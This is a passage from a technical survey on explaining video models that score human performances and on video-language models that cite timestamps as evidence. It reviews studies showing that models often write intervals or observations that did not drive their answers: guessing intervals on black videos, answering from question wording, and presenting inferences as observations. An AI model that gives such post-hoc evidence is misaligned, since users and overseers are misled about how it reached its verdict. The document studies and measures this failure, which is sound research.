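| USC | 0.488 | 0.595 | 0.677 |
| St. Antonius | 0.629 | 0.687 | 0.724 |
| Houston Methodist | 0.551 | 0.617 | 0.697 |

The skill ratings often improved too, as measured by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that SAIS ranks a random high-skill sample above a random low-skill one. At USC, it rose from 0.849 to 0.859 for needle handling and from 0.822 to 0.850 for needle driving. These gains are no larger than the typical variation between training runs, but five of the six combinations of skill and hospital improved.

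TWIX trains a new output of SAIS to imitate human marks, and the evaluation then measures how well it imitates them. This training makes the highlights more plausible, but it can't by itself make them faithful, because the rating doesn't pass through the new output. Someone could delete that output after training and every rating would stay the same. A close match with the human marks therefore doesn't show that SAIS rates surgeons by looking at the right frames.

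TWIX could also help indirectly. Both outputs draw on the same layers, so learning to recognise the marked frames might change what the rating depends on. The improved ratings fit this idea, but if SAIS had improved by relying more on the frames the raters marked, we would expect the ratings and highlights to improve together. Instead, needle driving had the larger gains in ratings, though TWIX hardly changed how well its highlights agreed with the raters, while needle handling had much better highlights and only slightly better ratings. The extra labels may just have helped the shared layers learn about suturing. Blurring the marked frames before and after TWIX training, and comparing how much the ratings changed, would test more directly whether the rating came to depend on those frames.

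### Changing the video instead

Removal methods ask how the output responds to missing video, so they need no access to the inside of the model. Gaya-Morey, Buades-Rubio and colleagues (2024), in *REVEX*, adapted six of them from images and other data to video. One is LIME, which divides the video into regions, makes many copies with about half the regions hidden at random, and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a simple formula to the results:

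prediction ≈ β₀ + β₁z₁ + … + β_K z_K

Here zᵢ is 1 if region i is visible and 0 if it is hidden, so βᵢ estimates how much the region adds. If the model gives scores, βᵢ is in points. Instead of using this formula, RISE averages the model's predictions over all the copies in which a region is visible. If the regions are slices of time, either method would rank the segments of a performance.

Gaya-Morey and colleagues tested the methods on three networks that recognise actions such as playing the flute, using 90 videos that all three classified correctly. They divided each video into around 200 regions in space and time for most methods, and LIME and RISE each used 1,000 altered copies. To check a ranking, they hid the regions in order of importance and recorded the network's confidence in the correct action. The average confidence along the way is the deletion score, and lower is better. The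 insertion score comes from revealing the regions in the same order, and higher is better. These are the results for one of the networks, TimeSformer:

| Method | Deletion score | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.195 | 0.812 |
| RISE | 0.228 | 0.754 |
| Hiding one region at a time | 0.328 | 0.718 |
| Showing one region at a time | 0.502 | 0.592 |

Hiding one region at a time misses regions that can substitute for each other. Showing only one region produces a video unlike anything the network saw in training, so the network's response is weak evidence of how it handles a normal video.

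All these methods have the problem of what to put in place of the missing video. Gaya-Morey and colleagues used blur because black patches disrupted the networks so much that the region covered hardly mattered. They warn that any alteration, including blur, affects the prediction wherever it is applied, which is why deletion needs a control. They used the same blur to produce the explanations and to evaluate them. LIME fits a formula to the network's response to blur, so a test that measures that response probably favours LIME.

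The average overlap between the highlighted regions and the human labels, which were boxes drawn around the people in the videos, was below 20 per cent for every method. In a video of cricket bowling, the methods mostly highlighted the wicket, which lies outside the box around the bowler. The network may well have used the wicket to recognise cricket, so the low overlap isn't evidence that these explanations are unfaithful.

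### Dividing the score fairly

Hiding many random combinations of segments leaves open how to divide the credit when their effects overlap. Price and Damen (2020), in *Play Fair*, borrow a solution from game theory called the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a reward among players who earned it together. Imagine adding the segments to an empty video one at a time, in every possible order, while always playing those present in their original sequence. A segment's Shapley value is the average change in the score at the moment it joins. For segment i of n,

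φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [f(S with i) − f(S)]

where S runs over all the sets of segments that exclude i, and |S| is the number of segments in S. The values add up to the difference between the score for the whole video and the score for no video at all. Two segments that always have the same effect get the same value.

A hypothetical skating broadcast contains a clean spin, a fall and a slow-motion replay of the fall. Given no video, the model returns 6.0, the average score in its training data.

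| Segments shown | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 6.0 |
| Spin | 7.0 |
| Fall | 4.0 |
| Replay | 4.0 |
| Spin and fall | 5.0 |
| Spin and replay | 5.0 |
| Fall and replay | 4.0 |
| All three | 5.0 |

The spin always adds 1 point. The fall takes off 2 points if the replay isn't there yet and nothing if it is. Using the weights in the formula, its value is

φ(fall) = ⅓(4 − 6) + ⅙(5 − 7) + ⅙(4 − 4) + ⅓(5 − 5) = −1

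The replay also gets −1, and the three values add up to −1, the difference between 5.0 and 6.0. Deleting the fall alone would have left the score at 5.0, which would make the fall seem not to matter. The Shapley value avoids this mistake, but it averages over many edits and doesn't predict the result of any single one. A coach who reads "−1" beside the fall might expect the score to rise by a point without it, but the score would stay at 5.0.

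Price and Damen applied the method to single frames in models that recognise actions, such as closing a cupboard. To avoid filling gaps with grey or repeated frames, they left frames out completely and used models that accept sequences of different lengths. Where a model needed a fixed number of frames, they trained a set of small networks for different lengths and combined them. The explanation then describes this combined model, so the method can't simply be applied to an existing skating scorer with a fixed input. Testing every combination of frames in a 49-frame video would take about 10¹⁴ evaluations, which Price and Damen reduced to 49,000 by sampling.

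On average, four of the eight frames taken from a video lowered the score for the correct action. Removing the four frames with the lowest Shapley values raised accuracy by 20 per cent. Two methods that rank frames by gradients, meaning how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input, raised it by 7 or 8 per cent. The larger gain suggests that the Shapley values tracked the model's behaviour more closely. This procedure can't be used to build a better classifier, because choosing which frames to remove requires knowing the correct action.

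The methods also disagreed with one another, more in some models than in others. The correlations between Shapley values and the gradient methods were 0.85 and 0.89 in a model that scores frames separately and combines the scores, but only 0.60 and 0.56 in a model that uses relations between frames. Jain and Wallace found the same pattern in text, where explanations agreed best for models that don't mix their inputs. Explanations after the fact are therefore easiest to trust in models that score inputs separately, which also need them least.

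### Following the running summary

Thousands of runs per video are expensive, and Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026), in *READ*, try to get an explanation from a single one. READ works on VideoMamba, an action classifier that reads small patches of video in sequence and updates a running summary. In simplified form, each new summary is hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + xₜ, where xₜ comes from the new patch and aₜ determines how much of the old summary survives. Writing out the steps gives

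h_T = x_T + a_T x_{T−1} + a_T a_{T−1} x_{T−2} + …

The final summary is an exact sum with one term per patch, and each term fades as more patches follow it. READ calculates how much each term pushes the classifier towards the predicted action, then combines these contributions within each frame into a value for that frame.

The sum is exact only within one layer. VideoMamba has at least 24 layers, and READ uses an approximation across them. Each layer also multiplies its summary by a gate, a set of factors that depend on the video. When Trędowicz and colleagues used the gates from one video while the network processed another, the prediction switched to the first video's action in about 90 per cent of cases. READ includes the size of these factors but doesn't trace which frames determine them.

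Reading order also makes the explanations harder to interpret. VideoMamba reads the video backwards before it classifies, so the first frame enters the summary last and fades least. On one dataset, explanations for the medium-sized of the three networks peaked at the first frame in 67 per cent of videos with the rival method MambaLRP and 28 per cent with READ, when chance would give about 6 per cent. This preference may be a bias in the explanations, as Trędowicz and colleagues treat it, or the network may really depend more on its first frame. With the same network on another dataset, Something-Something v2, MambaLRP still favoured the first frame much more often than READ, and it did better in tests that removed and restored frames. READ did better in those tests on the other two datasets.

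Trędowicz and colleagues also tested whether the explanations depend on what the network has learned by replacing all its learned weights with random numbers and producing the explanations again. An explanation that barely changes can't reflect what the network learned. A fixed highlight in the centre of the picture fails this check, with a correlation of 1.00 between the explanations before and after, while READ and the three methods they compared it with all fell to between 0.01 and 0.06 on Something-Something v2. The check can rule out a bad method, but it doesn't help to choose among these four. Integrated Gradients had the lowest correlation, yet it had the worst results of the four when the researchers removed and restored whole frames on that dataset.

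A more revealing check compared each method's highlights for the predicted action with its highlights for a randomly chosen action. The correlation was close to zero for READ but 0.70 to 0.77 for Layer-CAM, so Layer-CAM's explanations for different actions would look much alike. READ's highlights matched human labels only moderately. In videos of practical tasks, the frame it highlighted most strongly fell inside the annotated step 53 to 59 per cent of the time, compared with 44 to 52 per cent for random highlights. These results all concern classifiers, and nobody has shown that READ works for a network that predicts a skating or surgical score.

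### When attention is called causal

*FineCausal* (Han, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) makes a stronger claim for attention in a model that scores dives. It divides a dive into forward movement, twist and entry, and uses attention between these stages to show how each affects the next. It writes this effect as P(Sₜ₊₁ | do(Sₜ)). In causal research, "do" means setting something to a chosen value and observing what follows, rather than just noticing what tends to occur with it.

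They build attention with a mask that lets each stage draw only on itself and earlier stages. The mask puts the information in the right order in time, but it doesn't set any stage to a chosen value. The resulting weights are ordinary attention weights, with the weaknesses already described.

The mask also gives more weight to the start of the dive. The forward stage can attend only to itself, the twist to two stages and the entry to all three. If every stage divided its attention equally, the forward stage would receive 1 + ½ + ⅓ of the 3 units available, or 61 per cent, while the twist would receive 28 per cent and the entry 11 per cent. Han and colleagues observe that the forward stage can dominate the attention map and connect this to the stage's importance for the performance, but the mask would produce some of that dominance even if the model had learned nothing about diving.

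Han and colleagues' evidence for the stage attention is mainly that it improves accuracy. Adding it to the rest of the model raised the rank correlation with the judges' scores from 0.9425 to 0.9447. They also show a dive that scored zero, in which a mistake at the start ruined the twist and the entry. This example doesn't show whether the model's score depends on the early stage, and they report no experiment that changes one stage and measures the effect. They could test this by replacing the vectors for the forward stage with those from a clean dive, leaving the other inputs alone, and measuring how much the predicted score rises.

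## What does a model do when it states the interval itself?

A video-language model states an interval as part of its text output, which is easy to produce but guarantees less than a segment built into the scoring. IRIS must cut out a segment before grading it, whereas a video-language model can write "41 to 46 seconds" without first isolating those seconds.

### Timestamps as text

The model turns a sample of frames into vectors and puts them in one sequence with the words of the question. Depending on the model, the time of each frame comes from a time written beside it or from a code for its position. The model then writes its output one token (a word, part of a word or a digit) at a time. Each token depends on the video, the question and everything the model has written so far. The model generates the digits in "41 seconds" the same way it generates the words around them.

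The sampling rate limits how precise the times can be. *TimeThink* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on two frames per second, so its input can't show exactly when something happened in the half second between frames. Some models give frame numbers instead of seconds.

In the one-pass format, the model writes the interval and the answer in a single output. EG-Reasoner, a model that Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) present in *EG-VQA*, first lists its evidence, then writes out its reasoning and finally answers. Each piece of evidence is an interval with a short description. One video in their dataset shows how to make a lemon battery. If someone asked what happens just before the alligator clips go on, an output in this format might look like this invented one:

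> Evidence: 34 to 53 seconds, copper wire and paper clips go into the lemons. 53 to 63 seconds, the person connects the alligator clips.
>
> Reasoning: The wire and paper clips are already in place when the alligator clips go on.
>
> Answer: The person puts in the copper wire and paper clips.

It is natural to read this as a record of someone finding the right moment and then answering from it. If V is the video, q the question, e the evidence and reasoning, and a the answer, then the probability of the whole output is

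p(e, a | V, q) = p(e | V, q) · p(a | V, q, e)

The last term still contains all of V, so when the model writes its answer, its input includes the whole video plus a few tokens stating the interval. Those tokens may influence the answer, but so may any part of the video. If the model writes its answer first, the stated interval cannot have influenced it.

TimeThink's model cites intervals throughout its reasoning. At each of these steps, it only writes a reference to frames it already has and receives no new ones, although Li and colleagues describe the step as inspecting a stretch of the video.

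### Watching the segment again

Other systems do go back to the video. *CaC* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a model that checks AI-generated videos for flaws, such as a deformed hand or an object that vanishes. In the first pass, it receives the whole video at four frames per second and outputs a verdict, the type of flaw and the range of frames that contains it. Software then cuts out that range and resamples it at eight frames per second. In the second pass, the model receives only this clip and its reasoning from the first pass, and gives a final verdict with boxes drawn around the flaw. If the second pass doesn't confirm the flaw, the video counts as normal.

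This recovers part of the guarantee that IRIS had, because frames outside the clip can affect the final verdict only through the choice of clip and the text carried over from the first pass. But that text weakens the guarantee considerably, since it already contains a verdict based on the whole video. The second pass could examine the clip closely or mostly repeat the first pass.

### What the rewards score

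In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce example outputs, including their timestamps, token by token. Reinforcement learning instead lets the model write several outputs for the same video and question and gives each one a reward. EG-Reasoner, TimeThink and CaC all use a method called GRPO, which compares each output with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

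Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The reward is usually a weighted sum of a format reward for following the required layout, an answer reward for how well the answer matches the correct one, and an overlap reward for how much the claimed interval overlaps the annotated one.

Here are four invented outputs, all in the right format, with answer and overlap rewards that have equal weight:

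| Output | Answer reward | Overlap reward | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, good interval | 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 | +1.41 |
| Right answer, wrong interval | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | +0.16 |
| Wrong answer, good interval | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.16 |
| Wrong answer, wrong interval | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |

Training slightly reinforces the right answer with the wrong interval. Giving a reward only when both are right could fix that, but the reward would still depend only on the text and the labels. The output in the top row, for example, earns 1.8 whether the model got its answer from the interval or chose the answer first and then found an interval to match. To reward the link between interval and answer, training would have to include changing the video and checking whether the answer changes too.

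TimeThink separates the two signals even further. All tokens in the reasoning and the answer get the advantage for the answer and format, but only the reasoning tokens also get half of a separate advantage for the intervals they cite. The interval reward can still affect answers indirectly, because the same network writes both the reasoning and the answer, and the answer follows the reasoning.

TimeThink's labels may also encourage post-rationalisation. Li and colleagues used a larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, rather than people, to rate how relevant each clip was to a question and its answer, and kept the clips with high ratings as evidence. Because the larger model had the answer when it rated the clips, TimeThink's interval reward favours naming the seconds that fit a known answer, which a good rationalisation would also do.

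### A judge for computer agents

A reward model makes judgements that serve as rewards for training another system. In *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one called ExeVRM, which watches a recording of a person or program using a computer and decides whether the task succeeded. The recording contains one screenshot per step and plays at one frame per second. If the task failed, ExeVRM can also mark the time range of the first error, which would help a developer find it without replaying the whole session.

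Public recordings of computer use mostly show successes. To create failures, Song and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a successful recording and had it write a different instruction that would have been plausible on the same screens. It also marked the step where the mismatch became evident. However, at that step the person or agent in the recording was doing the original task correctly, so these errors may look quite different from real mistakes, such as clicking the wrong button. The training data also includes real failures by 30 agents.

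Song and colleagues tested ExeVRM on ExeVR-Bench, a set of 789 recordings, about half of which show a success. ExeVRM judged 84.7 per cent correctly, compared with 80.3 per cent for Seed-2.0 Pro, 75.0 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 67.7 per cent for the model ExeVRM was trained from. Annotators had also marked the first error in 200 recordings, and ExeVRM's intervals overlapped with theirs more than those of any other model tested.

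ExeVRM loses its lead in accuracy on recordings of AI agents using Ubuntu, where it scored 82.5 per cent and Seed-2.0 Pro scored 85.1. Song and colleagues say that ExeVRM struggles when an agent fails a few times before succeeding, for example by clicking several nearby spreadsheet cells before the right one. It may mistake the eventual success for a failure. The interval it marks might then contain a click that was wrong but did no harm.

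Computer tasks also make post-rationalisation easy, because the last screenshot often shows whether the task succeeded. A model could base its verdict on that screenshot and then look back for the step that seems most wrong.

### Finding flaws before scoring a video

CaC's training data contains about 15,000 flawed videos and as many normal ones. Human experts marked the frames and regions with flaws, and these marks supply most of the reward:

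| Part of the reward | Possible values | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Valid format in both passes | −1 to 0 | 1 |
| Correct verdict | −1 or 0 | 2 |
| Match with the labelled types of flaw | 0 to 1 | 2 |
| Overlap with the annotated frames | 0 to 1 | 2 |
| Overlap with the annotated boxes | 0 to 1 | 5 |

For a normal video, only format and verdict count. A perfect output for a flawed video earns 9 points, all for naming and locating the flaw, while a wrong verdict loses 2 points. When a flaw is hard to see, the penalties for missing or misplacing it are halved. Boxes count only on frames in both the claimed and annotated ranges, so a clip from the wrong part of the video loses the points for both time and place.

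On a test set of 500 normal and 500 flawed videos, CaC classified 81.7 per cent correctly, while no other model exceeded 56.0 per cent. It caught 91.0 per cent of the flawed videos but also called 27.6 per cent of the normal ones flawed. The intervals it stated had an average overlap of 0.695 with the annotated ones, compared with 0.163 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On videos from a separate source, its accuracy fell to 74.4 per cent and it caught only 56.4 per cent of the flawed ones.

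Wang and colleagues also trained versions of CaC with parts missing:

| Version | Accuracy | Flawed videos caught | Normal videos recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full CaC | 81.7% | 91.0% | 72.4% |
| One pass instead of two | 73.4% | 80.2% | 66.6% |
| No reinforcement learning | 67.4% | 60.0% | 74.8% |
| No reward for overlap in time | 62.9% | 48.4% | 77.4% |

When trained without the reward for overlap in time, CaC misses more than half of the flawed videos and does slightly better on normal ones. We would expect this if the second pass examines the clip. A badly chosen clip contains no flaw, so the second pass finds nothing and the video counts as normal. This is promising evidence that CaC's verdict depends on its claimed interval, but it is indirect, because the versions were trained differently and may differ in other ways. Giving the full model a clip from the wrong part of the video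 would test this more directly.

When CaC serves as a reward model, it turns its final verdict into a number using the probabilities it assigns to the words "normal" and "abnormal":

score = P(normal) / (P(normal) + P(abnormal))

The interval does not appear in this formula, so it can affect the score only by determining the input to the second pass. A video generator trained on the score also gets no direct information about where the flaw was. The score is still useful for training. Experts found flaws at a rate of 29.0 per cent in videos from the original generator, 24.1 per cent after training with a general reward model, and 17.3 per cent after training with both that model and CaC.

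### General models as judges of human performance

ExeVRM and CaC were both trained for their tasks. In April 2026, Monte e Freitas and colleagues published tests of general models from three families on exercises, diving and skating. In one test, a model was given a video of an exercise and a single guideline, such as keeping the back straight, and had to decide whether the person followed it. Balanced accuracy, which weights correct and incorrect performances equally, was between 52 and 57 per cent, compared with 50 for guessing. For dives, the rank correlation between the models' scores and the judges' was between 0.06 and 0.26.

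The models tended to report that people had performed the exercises correctly. They also changed their verdicts when Monte e Freitas and colleagues described errors to avoid instead of the correct form, even though both descriptions gave the same information. To remove these biases, the researchers showed the models two performances and asked which was better. The models chose correctly in 56 to 59 per cent of skating pairs and 52 to 62 per cent of diving pairs. They did much better when the two scores were far apart, so they have some ability to judge quality.

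The models' written reasoning sometimes relied on what usually happens. One model wrote, "The person is in a squat, so the trunk is likely parallel." It inferred the trunk's position from the name of the exercise, although the sentence sounds like an observation. Asking models to describe the video in detail before answering didn't reliably help. A description placed before an answer can look like evidence even when the model has inferred it from general knowledge.

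Unlike these tests, *FitAQA* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could find when an error occurred. It tested judging and locating separately, using 30 bodyweight exercises and 38 kinds of error. For judging, a model received a short clip and had to classify one aspect of the exercise as correct or incorrect. For locating, it received a longer video and a description of an error, and had to find every interval in which that error happened.

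| Model | Judging: errors caught | Judging: F1 | Locating: average overlap | Locating: overlap of at least 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.6% | 72.1 | 0.440 | 25.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.3% | 57.8 | 0.475 | 27.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 37.4% | 47.1 | 0.376 | 19.3% |
| Random answers | 50.0% | 54.1 | – | – |
| Always the whole video | – | – | 0.232 | 0.0% |

F1 combines the share of real errors that a model caught with the share of its reported errors that were real. Gemini 3.1 Pro was much better than GPT-5.5 at judging, but GPT-5.5 was slightly better at locating, so the two abilities are at least partly separate. The locating questions name the error, so a model can do well on them without being able to notice the error on its own. Because the two tasks use different videos, we can't tell from the results how often a model both catches an error and finds the right seconds.

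GPT-5.5's errors suggest that it often marks where the exercise happens rather than where the fault occurs. In a video of high knees, the thighs stayed too low only in the early repetitions, but the model marked almost the whole exercise. In a video of butt kicks, it marked cleaner repetitions that came after the faulty ones, which had too little movement.

Zheng and colleagues then gave the models a correct description of the relevant posture or movement in neutral words. GPT-5.5's F1 for judging rose from 57.8 to 94.4, and it was 95.8 with the description alone. Part of this gain comes from the test's design, because the researchers derived each verdict from the same description. Still, the result shows that GPT-5.5 can judge an exercise from a sentence about it and that its main difficulty is identifying what happened in the video. In the one-pass format, a verdict might therefore follow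 faithfully from the model's written evidence even if that evidence is wrong about the video.

The newest models in these two evaluations are GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the scores are not an upper limit on what models can do. GPT-6.1 Sol's higher correlation in Ding and colleagues' tests suggests that later general models may judge better, although those tests used different tasks.

### Correct answers and correct evidence

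Question-answering benchmarks can check the answer and the interval on the same video. An early example is NExT-GQA, which Xiao and colleagues introduced in 2024. As Li and colleagues describe its rule, an answer counts only if it is correct and at least half of the claimed interval lies inside the annotated one. This share is called intersection over prediction:

IoP = time the two intervals share / length of the claimed interval

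If the annotated interval runs from second 20 to second 30 and the model claims seconds 24 to 26, the IoP is 1, but the ordinary overlap is only 0.2. A brief moment from the right event therefore passes the rule, while a claim that covers most of the video fails.

Huang and colleagues ran several models on NExT-GQA:

| Model | Correct answers | Correct answers with a fitting interval |
|---|---|---|
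| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 72.7% | 11.1% |
| VideoChat-R1.5 | 77.9% | 9.1% |
| VideoChat-R1 | 75.6% | 20.7% |
| EG-Reasoner | 78.7% | 23.3% |

Even for EG-Reasoner, only about three in ten correct answers came with a fitting interval. VideoChat-R1.5 answered more questions correctly than Qwen2.5-VL-7B but gave fewer fitting intervals. In Li and colleagues' own tests, TimeThink scored 29.1 per cent on the combined measure. The same base model scored 28.2 per cent after reinforcement learning without rewards for intervals in the reasoning.

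Huang and colleagues' benchmark, EG-VQA, has stricter requirements for evidence. It has 11,838 questions about 2,067 videos, and models write their own answers instead of choosing from a list. To count, each piece of evidence a model claims must match an annotated piece in both timing and description. If a model claims three pieces, the annotation contains two, and only one pair matches, precision is 1/3 and recall is 1/2. The evidence score is then 0.4, or 40 on the scale below. A joint score requires both the answer and the evidence to be right on the same question.

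| | Correct answers, strict | Evidence score | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 56.7% | 56.3 | 33.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 32.1% | 10.6 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4o | 28.8% | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| EG-Reasoner | 26.9% | 12.3 | 7.1 |

GPT-4o answers slightly more questions correctly than EG-Reasoner, but its evidence score is only about a quarter as high. People do much better than any model on both measures, yet they also often disagree with the annotation. Some of these disagreements may be mistakes, but a question can also have more than one good piece of evidence.

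EG-VQA and NExT-GQA both measure agreement with an annotation, although Huang and colleagues call what they measure "evidence faithfulness". In EG-VQA, the annotation is only partly human. People checked the times and descriptions of events in each video, but GPT-4o wrote the questions and answers and chose which events counted as evidence. Two other models then checked its choices, and people settled their disagreements.

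Experiments with different rewards show that training can improve a model's answers without improving its evidence. When Huang and colleagues trained VideoChat-R1 on their data with no reward for evidence, its accuracy under a more lenient standard rose from 32.2 to 40.3 per cent, while its evidence score fell from 7.7 to 6.5. The same kind of training raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 28.0 to 36.2 per cent. Adding the evidence reward raised its accuracy further, to 42.7 per cent, and its evidence score from 4.2 to 12.3.

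The last result is the best argument for rewarding evidence, since the model got better at both tasks. It may have learned to find the right events and answer from them. But the evidence reward also trains it to describe events accurately, which could improve its answers even if they don't depend on the intervals it writes. The scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, because a model that gives a correct answer and a correct interval might still answer correctly with those seconds removed from the video.

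## How can a model name the right interval without using it?

A model may get its answer from the wording of the question or from other parts of the video, and the interval may be a guess. Most of the evidence comes from question answering and temporal grounding, so the exact rates may not apply to models that score performances.

### Answering from the question alone

Suppose the question is what a man does after cracking eggs into a bowl, and the options are whisking them, painting a fence, washing a car and reading. A model can pick whisking from the text alone and then find the seconds in which the man whisks. Its interval is right, even though the model didn't use it to choose the answer.

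To measure how many questions a model can answer without the video, Shu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open video-language model, only the questions and answer options from four benchmarks with annotated intervals, including NExT-GQA. It answered about 40 per cent correctly, well above chance.

This shortcut is hard to notice in ordinary videos because events usually happen in the expected order. In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026) rearranged the steps in cooking videos so that the expected answer was wrong. A dish might be served before it was cooked, for example. When asked about the order, people answered 94.9 per cent of questions correctly, Gemini 2.5 Pro 69.1 per cent and Qwen2.5-VL-7B 20.4 per cent. Across this test and two others that used blank or unrelated videos, 56 to 70 per cent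 of each model's errors came from choosing the option that sounded most plausible from the text.

A model that scores performances usually has less text to work from, but the name of an exercise can be enough. The model that inferred a parallel trunk from the word "squat" used this shortcut.

### The same evidence elsewhere in the video

Shu and colleagues also deleted the annotated segment from the video for each question that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had answered correctly. The model still answered about 90 per cent of these questions correctly on all four benchmarks. In a sample from NExT-GQA, it kept 90.8 per cent of its correct answers with the annotated segment deleted, and 97.3 per cent with a random segment of the same length deleted instead.

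Shu and colleagues attribute about 40 of the 90 points to the text of the questions and most of the other 50 to evidence elsewhere in the video. This split is rough because the 40 per cent is a share of all questions, while the 90 per cent is a share of those the model answered correctly. In the NExT-GQA sample, the model answered 76.1 per cent of questions correctly with the full video, so the text could account for about half of its correct answers.

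Evidence outside the annotated interval does matter in some cases, though. Shu and colleagues show three NExT-GQA questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered incorrectly without the video but correctly with only the annotated segment removed. For each question, other frames show the same activity. Two other models also answered all three correctly without the segment.

Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026), in *Does the Model Use What It Cites?*, found similar redundancy with boxes instead of intervals. They trained small models to support each reasoning step by citing a box around a person or object at a particular moment. In videos of everyday life, blacking out the cited boxes changed 2.3 per cent of the correct answers, while blacking out boxes of the same size elsewhere on the same frames changed 2.1 per cent.

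The models received 16 frames per video. A citation covered only two of them, but the cited person or object was visible in 14 on average. When Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy blacked out that person or object in every frame, 10.2 per cent of correct answers changed, compared with 5.5 per cent for the control. So if a model cited a dog, its answer might depend on the dog but hardly at all on the two frames it cited.

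Long performances probably contain a lot of this redundancy. Someone who rounds their back in one squat is likely to do it in the next, and a surgeon who fumbles one stitch may fumble others. A model could mark one clear instance of the fault even though its score depended on every instance.

### Guessing the interval

In temporal grounding, the answer is an interval of the video, and a model can give one without any information from the frames. When Jin and colleagues replaced every frame with black, Qwen2.5-VL-7B still returned an interval for 12 per cent of the questions. After fine-tuning on 2,400 examples with timestamps, it did so for 78 per cent. Time-R1 and TimeZero, two public models trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with rewards for overlap, did so for 80 and 97 per cent respectively.

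When the video is black, the model still has the description of the event and the length of the video. Fine-tuning probably makes guessing more common because every training example ends with an interval, so the model rarely learns to respond that the event is missing. The order of the prompt also affects guessing. The original model returned an interval for 58 per cent of black videos when the description came before the video.

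Most of these guesses are wrong. The fine-tuned model's intervals for black videos were correct (an overlap of at least 0.5) on 14 per cent of all questions, compared with about 57 per cent for real videos. Jin and colleagues also trained a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a reward for overlap. Of the questions this model newly answered correctly, it still answered only 4.5 per cent correctly with a black screen, so guessing explains little of its improvement. A black video is also unlike ordinary input, so a model that guesses there may not guess when it has real frames. But the test shows that a model can write "20.8 to 30.0 seconds" without any visual evidence.

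### Fitting the labellers' habits

Guesses are correct more often when the annotated intervals follow a pattern. On Charades-STA, always answering "0 to 10 seconds" is correct for 31.7 per cent of questions, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which is given the video, is correct for 48.0 per cent.

The TimeLens project later annotated the same videos again. For 870 questions that appear with identical wording in both sets of labels, Jin and colleagues compared the same predictions with each set:

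| Model | Correct, original labels | Correct, TimeLens labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.5% | 36.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fine-tuned on timestamps | 62.2% | 33.1% |
| TimeZero | 71.3% | 36.1% |
| VideoChat-R1 | 71.1% | 37.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 63.1% | 53.7% |
| TimeLens-8B | 43.2% | 62.4% |

TimeZero leads Qwen2.5-VL-7B by almost 19 points under the original labels but trails it slightly under the new ones. TimeLens-8B, trained from Qwen3-VL-8B on the TimeLens project's data, goes from last place in the table to first. Across nine models built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the rank correlation between the two sets of results is only 0.15. The gap between the best and worst of the nine shrinks from 20 points to 6, so fairly small differences determine the second ranking.

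Much of the disagreement is about how long an interval should be. Jin and colleagues took TimeLens-8B's predictions for the full test set, kept the centre of each interval and changed every length to 8 seconds. Accuracy under the original labels rose from 41.7 to 67.8 per cent. Giving each interval the exact length of its annotation raised accuracy only slightly further, to 68.5 per cent. TimeLens-8B was already finding roughly the right moment, and the 26-point gain came from using a single length that reflected the labellers' habits.

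A model can therefore increase its overlap with labellers' intervals by learning how long those intervals tend to be, even if it gets no better at finding the event. The same could happen in surgical scoring if raters tended to mark a similar stretch of every low-skill video.

### Two outputs from the same features

A network can also find both the right interval and the right score without connecting them. Let h be the vectors it computes from the video, and suppose it has two outputs:

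score = f(h)  interval = g(h)

Training fits f to the judges' scores and g to the labellers' intervals. Judges take points off for stumbles and labellers mark them, so a low score and a marked stumble will often appear together. But deleting g, like deleting TWIX's extra output, would not change any score. If f also responds to the stumble, the interval is still a good guide to the score. However, f may fit the judges' scores equally well by relying on speed and posture instead, like model B in the earlier example.

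Writing the interval before the answer doesn't guarantee a connection either. A video-language model still has the whole video in its input when it answers, and its internal vectors may already favour one answer before it writes the first digit of the interval. If e is the written interval, and V, q and a are again the video, question and answer, the interval matters only if replacing it with another, e′, changes the probabilities of the answers:

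p(a | V, q, e) ≠ p(a | V, q, e′)

If the two sides are equal for every e′, the interval has no effect on the answer, even though it comes first.

Shu and colleagues tested two models on questions where the model's claimed interval had missed the evidence. Video-Thinker writes an interval and an answer in one pass, while Video-o3 cuts out the claimed segment and processes it again, with the full video still in its input. When they substituted the correct interval and let the model continue, accuracy rose by only 1.6 points for Video-Thinker and 3.4 for Video-o3, though the samples were small (128 and 103 questions, respectively). The result for Video-o3 is more surprising because the correction gave it the right clip to examine.

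This experiment tests only whether the answer follows the written interval. A deletion test checks whether the answer depends on the video inside the interval, which a model could use without referring to the timestamps it wrote.

Training data can encourage a model to name the right interval without using it. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy gave a larger model the correct answers to their examples from everyday videos and had it write the reasoning steps. They used each set of steps twice, once with the correct option and the answer "yes" and once with a wrong option and the answer "no". In 92 of the 100 examples they checked, the steps only located and described things, such as a white dog. Knowing where the dog is may not help much in deciding what the baby did when the dog walked away, so the small model has to get that from elsewhere in its input.

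### The precedent in written reasoning

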